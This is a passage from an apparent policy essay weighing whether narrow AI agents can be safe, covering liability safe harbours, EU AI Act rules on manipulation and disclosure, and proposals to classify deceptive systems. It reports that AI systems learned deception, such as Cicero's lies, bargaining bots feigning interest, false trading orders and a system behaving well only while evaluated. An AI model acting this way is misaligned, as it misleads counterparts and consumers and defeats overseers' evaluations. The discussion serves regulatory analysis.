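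Under his proposal, developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm whether or not they were careless. *Keep the Future Human* (chapter 8, "How to not build AGI") offers "safe harbors" to systems "in which one of those properties is lacking or guaranteed to be manageable". Their developers would return to ordinary liability, under which a victim usually has to prove fault. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would keep its existing regulation and avoid the extra liability.

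To qualify for the safe harbour, a developer must prepare a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system meets the conditions, and a government agency or an auditor it has accredited must approve the case. Small systems need only a credible estimate of the computation they use. The threshold for counting as small would be at most 10^26 training operations, which is a tenth of Aguirre's proposed cap and five times the estimate he cites for GPT-4. The Stratego program Ataraxos was cheap to train and would fall far below that, so its developers would not need a safety case.

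Aguirre also proposes safety regulation in tiers, which would take longer to introduce:

| Strong in | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, plus features such as a permanent off-switch |

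A fifth tier would ban anything above the caps on computation.

These tiers don't treat narrow systems as safe by default. Aguirre gives financial trading bots as an example of strong autonomy, so a bot that also traded as well as an expert would need registration and audits. In the next chapter of Keep the Future Human, *Engineering the future*, he lists AlphaGo and a simple auction-bidding bot among the least problematic systems, but he expects systems with two of the properties to take major effort to manage. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can still injure someone, and uncontrollable AI to a pet tiger.

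The liability rule is more lenient than the tiers. An expert trading bot could qualify for the safe harbour if it is shown to be narrow, even if it is not shown to trade honestly.

### The objection from game-playing agents

The case against relying on narrowness has four premises:

1. Some agents act on their own and are superhuman, although they are narrow.
2. Some narrow agents learned to mislead others without being told to.
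3. Some real tasks reward the same conduct.
4. A system trained for such a task may learn that conduct and harm people who never agreed to it.

Therefore, narrowness alone does not show that a system is safe.

The evidence supports the first premise if autonomy in Aguirre's sense requires actions that matter in the real world. Pluribus and Ataraxos choose every move themselves, but their moves normally affect only a game, so they have little autonomy by that definition.

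The second premise also has support from the bargaining programs that Lewis and colleagues built, which feigned interest in worthless items. These programs are better evidence than the best-known examples, Cicero and AlphaStar. Cicero's training never rewarded it for a successful lie, and nobody has established that AlphaStar feinted.

The third premise is well supported as a claim about incentives, because traders and negotiators can profit from misleading others. The fourth is partly an assumption, because programs have been shown to learn to mislead others in laboratory negotiations and simulated markets, but there is no established case from real use.

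The conclusion holds despite this gap because it needs only a realistic possibility of harm. It also has support that doesn't depend on deception, since pricing software appears to have raised petrol margins in Germany without misleading anyone. But the argument doesn't show that narrow systems are as dangerous as general ones, and Aguirre could accept it without changing his tiers.

It does count against his liability rule. Suppose a trading program discovers by itself that false orders are profitable. Under ordinary liability, the developer can argue that nobody foresaw this and nobody was careless. That defence is weaker now that researchers have published simulations of the same behaviour, but a victim would still have to win the argument in court.

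### Three replies

A narrow system can do harm only through the actions available to it, but this limits the kind of harm more than the amount. If software that can only set prices adds 2 cents to every litre of petrol, a station that sells 3 million litres a year takes an extra €60,000 from its customers, and 1,000 such stations take €60 million.

Developers can tighten the limits on a system, for example by capping the size of a trading program's orders, but they then need evidence that the remaining risk is low. Aguirre asks for an estimated probability of failure and a justification for it. After KataGo's defeats, that justification would have to include tests against attackers trained to make the system fail, as well as ordinary tests.

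A second reply is that fraud, competition and market laws already cover this conduct. Where these laws apply, they are often the better tool, because they cover the harmful act whether a person or a program commits it. Park and colleagues also want governments to enforce existing laws against deceptive AI. The European Commission explains in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices that the EU's AI Act leaves other laws in force. A system that the Act permits can still break consumer or data-protection law.

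However, many of these laws require an agreement or intent. Competition law can apply to firms that agree to keep prices high, but the simulated traders in Dou and colleagues' study sustained high profits without an agreement. Fraud usually requires that someone meant to deceive, and perhaps no one did if a program found the strategy during training. Even where the law applies, investigators may need training records that only the company has. These are reasons to close particular gaps in the law, but they don't require a separate regime for every narrow system.

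The third reply is that the unauthorised computer intrusions reported in 2026 involved general-purpose agents, not narrow ones. This is a good reason to deal with general-purpose agents first, but it is weak evidence that narrow systems are harmless. A pricing program can overcharge customers even though it cannot break into a computer network. A false offer in a private negotiation is also harder to recognise than an intrusion.

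### What EU law requires on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and these bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator. The ban on manipulation and deception has four conditions:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
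- The techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers systems built for one purpose as well as general-purpose ones, and it applies even if nobody intended the deception. The European Commission notes that a system may learn deceptive techniques simply because they improve its performance at its task, citing Park and colleagues and Ward and colleagues. It also gives the example of a system that behaves well only while being evaluated, citing the collection that includes Ofria's organisms that played dead. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

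The ban would probably catch few of the strategies that narrow programs have learned. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban's conditions as a high threshold. Financial harm counts only if it is significant, so a supplier who accepts a slightly worse deal from a program that feigned interest may not have lost enough. False orders that fool only other trading programs don't obviously distort a person's decision. Keeping petrol prices high involves no deceptive technique. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, also recommend interpreting the bans narrowly.

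### What EU law requires on disclosure

Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Commission approved the text of the guidelines on 20 July and planned to adopt them formally once they were translated into every official language (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026), but the duty does not depend on their adoption. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that postponed other parts of the Act, left the duty largely untouched, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

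Providers don't have to tell people that they are dealing with AI if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would realise it. The European Commission wants this exception read narrowly. According to the law firm Covington, a draft of the guidelines suggested that AI characters in video games may qualify but that chatbots on online helpdesks may not. A games lawyer writing for Chambers adds that whether a game's AI characters qualify depends partly on the game's audience.

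The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that the duty applies only when the system communicates directly with a person. A program that negotiates with a supplier's sales staff by email would normally have to identify itself, but one that only posts share orders or petrol prices probably would not.

It is less clear whether the duty would have covered Cicero's league in 2022. It was not obvious to Cicero's opponents that they were playing a program. The Act excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research, which might describe Cicero. A separate exclusion covers research and testing before a product's release, but not tests in real-world conditions, for which the Act generally requires participants' informed consent.

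Park and colleagues proposed similar "bot-or-not" laws that would require chatbots to introduce themselves as AI. Disclosure would have corrected the false belief that Cicero was human, but it would not have made Cicero's promises more reliable. The people who later played Cicero knowing it was an AI were poor at telling which of its messages were false.

Disclosure can also reduce cooperation. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* cites an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. People cooperated more with programs that hid what they were. That loss of cooperation may still be acceptable, since people who stop cooperating when they learn the truth had been relying on a false assumption.

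### Classifying systems by their ability to deceive

Park and colleagues' main proposal in *AI Deception* goes much further than disclosure. The AI Act sorts systems into minimal, limited, high and unacceptable risk, and bans the last group. They argue that any system capable of deception should count as high or unacceptable risk by default, including special-use systems such as Cicero. Developers of high-risk systems would have to:

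- test regularly for deception and tell users about the risks
- keep logs of the system's outputs and report incidents to regulators
- flag outputs that may be deceptive
- allow effective human oversight and provide backup systems that can correct deceptive behaviour
- protect the model from theft

They would also have to delay release until reliable tests had shown the system to be trustworthy.

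Park and colleagues argue that the research behind programs like AlphaStar and Cicero needs oversight even if these programs only play games, because it can help other people build deceptive products. They suggest that an ethics board might have asked Meta to use a collaborative game instead of Diplomacy.

This answer is about research methods, so it applies even to a program that can only play. But Starace and colleagues traced no fraud to a game program in their review. A collaborative game would also have left out negotiation between players whose interests partly conflict, which is what makes Diplomacy useful for research.

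The larger problem is that the proposal classifies systems by ability. Any competent poker program can bluff, and any capable language model can write a lie. If all of them are high-risk, the label no longer helps regulators decide what to inspect first. The AI Act instead classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Playing games, trading shares and setting petrol prices are not on that list as such.

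### Asking who is affected and whether they agreed

Another approach starts with the people a system can affect. Regulators would ask whether those people had agreed to a contest that allows such conduct, and whether they knew a program was taking part. The table applies these approaches to systems like those in earlier sections. Most entries are judgements, since no regulator has ruled on these cases.

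| System | Strong properties (Aguirre) | Risk class (Park and colleagues) | EU duty to disclose | Did those affected agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker program, openly identified | Intelligence | High or unacceptable | Already met | Yes |
| Cicero, playing undisclosed | Intelligence, arguably autonomy | High or unacceptable | Yes, unless the research exclusion applies | To being lied to, but not by a hidden program |
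| Negotiator that feigns interest | Autonomy | High or unacceptable | Yes, if it writes to a person | Partly |
| Expert trader that places false orders | Autonomy and intelligence | High or unacceptable | Probably not | No |
| Petrol-pricing program | Autonomy | Not covered, if it deceives nobody | Probably not | No |

Park and colleagues' default would put a poker program in the same class as an illegal market manipulator, and could miss the pricing program, the case with the best evidence of harm in real use. Asking who is affected separates these cases better. Similarly, according to Conventus Law, the draft EU guidelines exempted some video-game content from the requirement to mark AI-generated material because players know that the setting is fictional.

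Consent is often hard to judge. The website where Cicero played had a general notice about AI, which is much less than telling players that one of their opponents was a program. Professional negotiators may expect the other side to feign interest, but not to invent a competitor's quote. A lack of consent doesn't prove that anyone did wrong, only that regulators need to look at the effects. Drivers, for example, never agree to how a petrol station sets its prices, whether a person or a program sets them.

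The consent of a game's players does little to show that a general-purpose model is safe, because the model may later deal with customers who haven't consented. The developer of a narrow program can usually list the people it will affect before releasing it. Pluribus affects the other players at the table. Petrol-pricing software affects every driver who buys fuel at the stations that use it, and possibly those who buy from competing stations.
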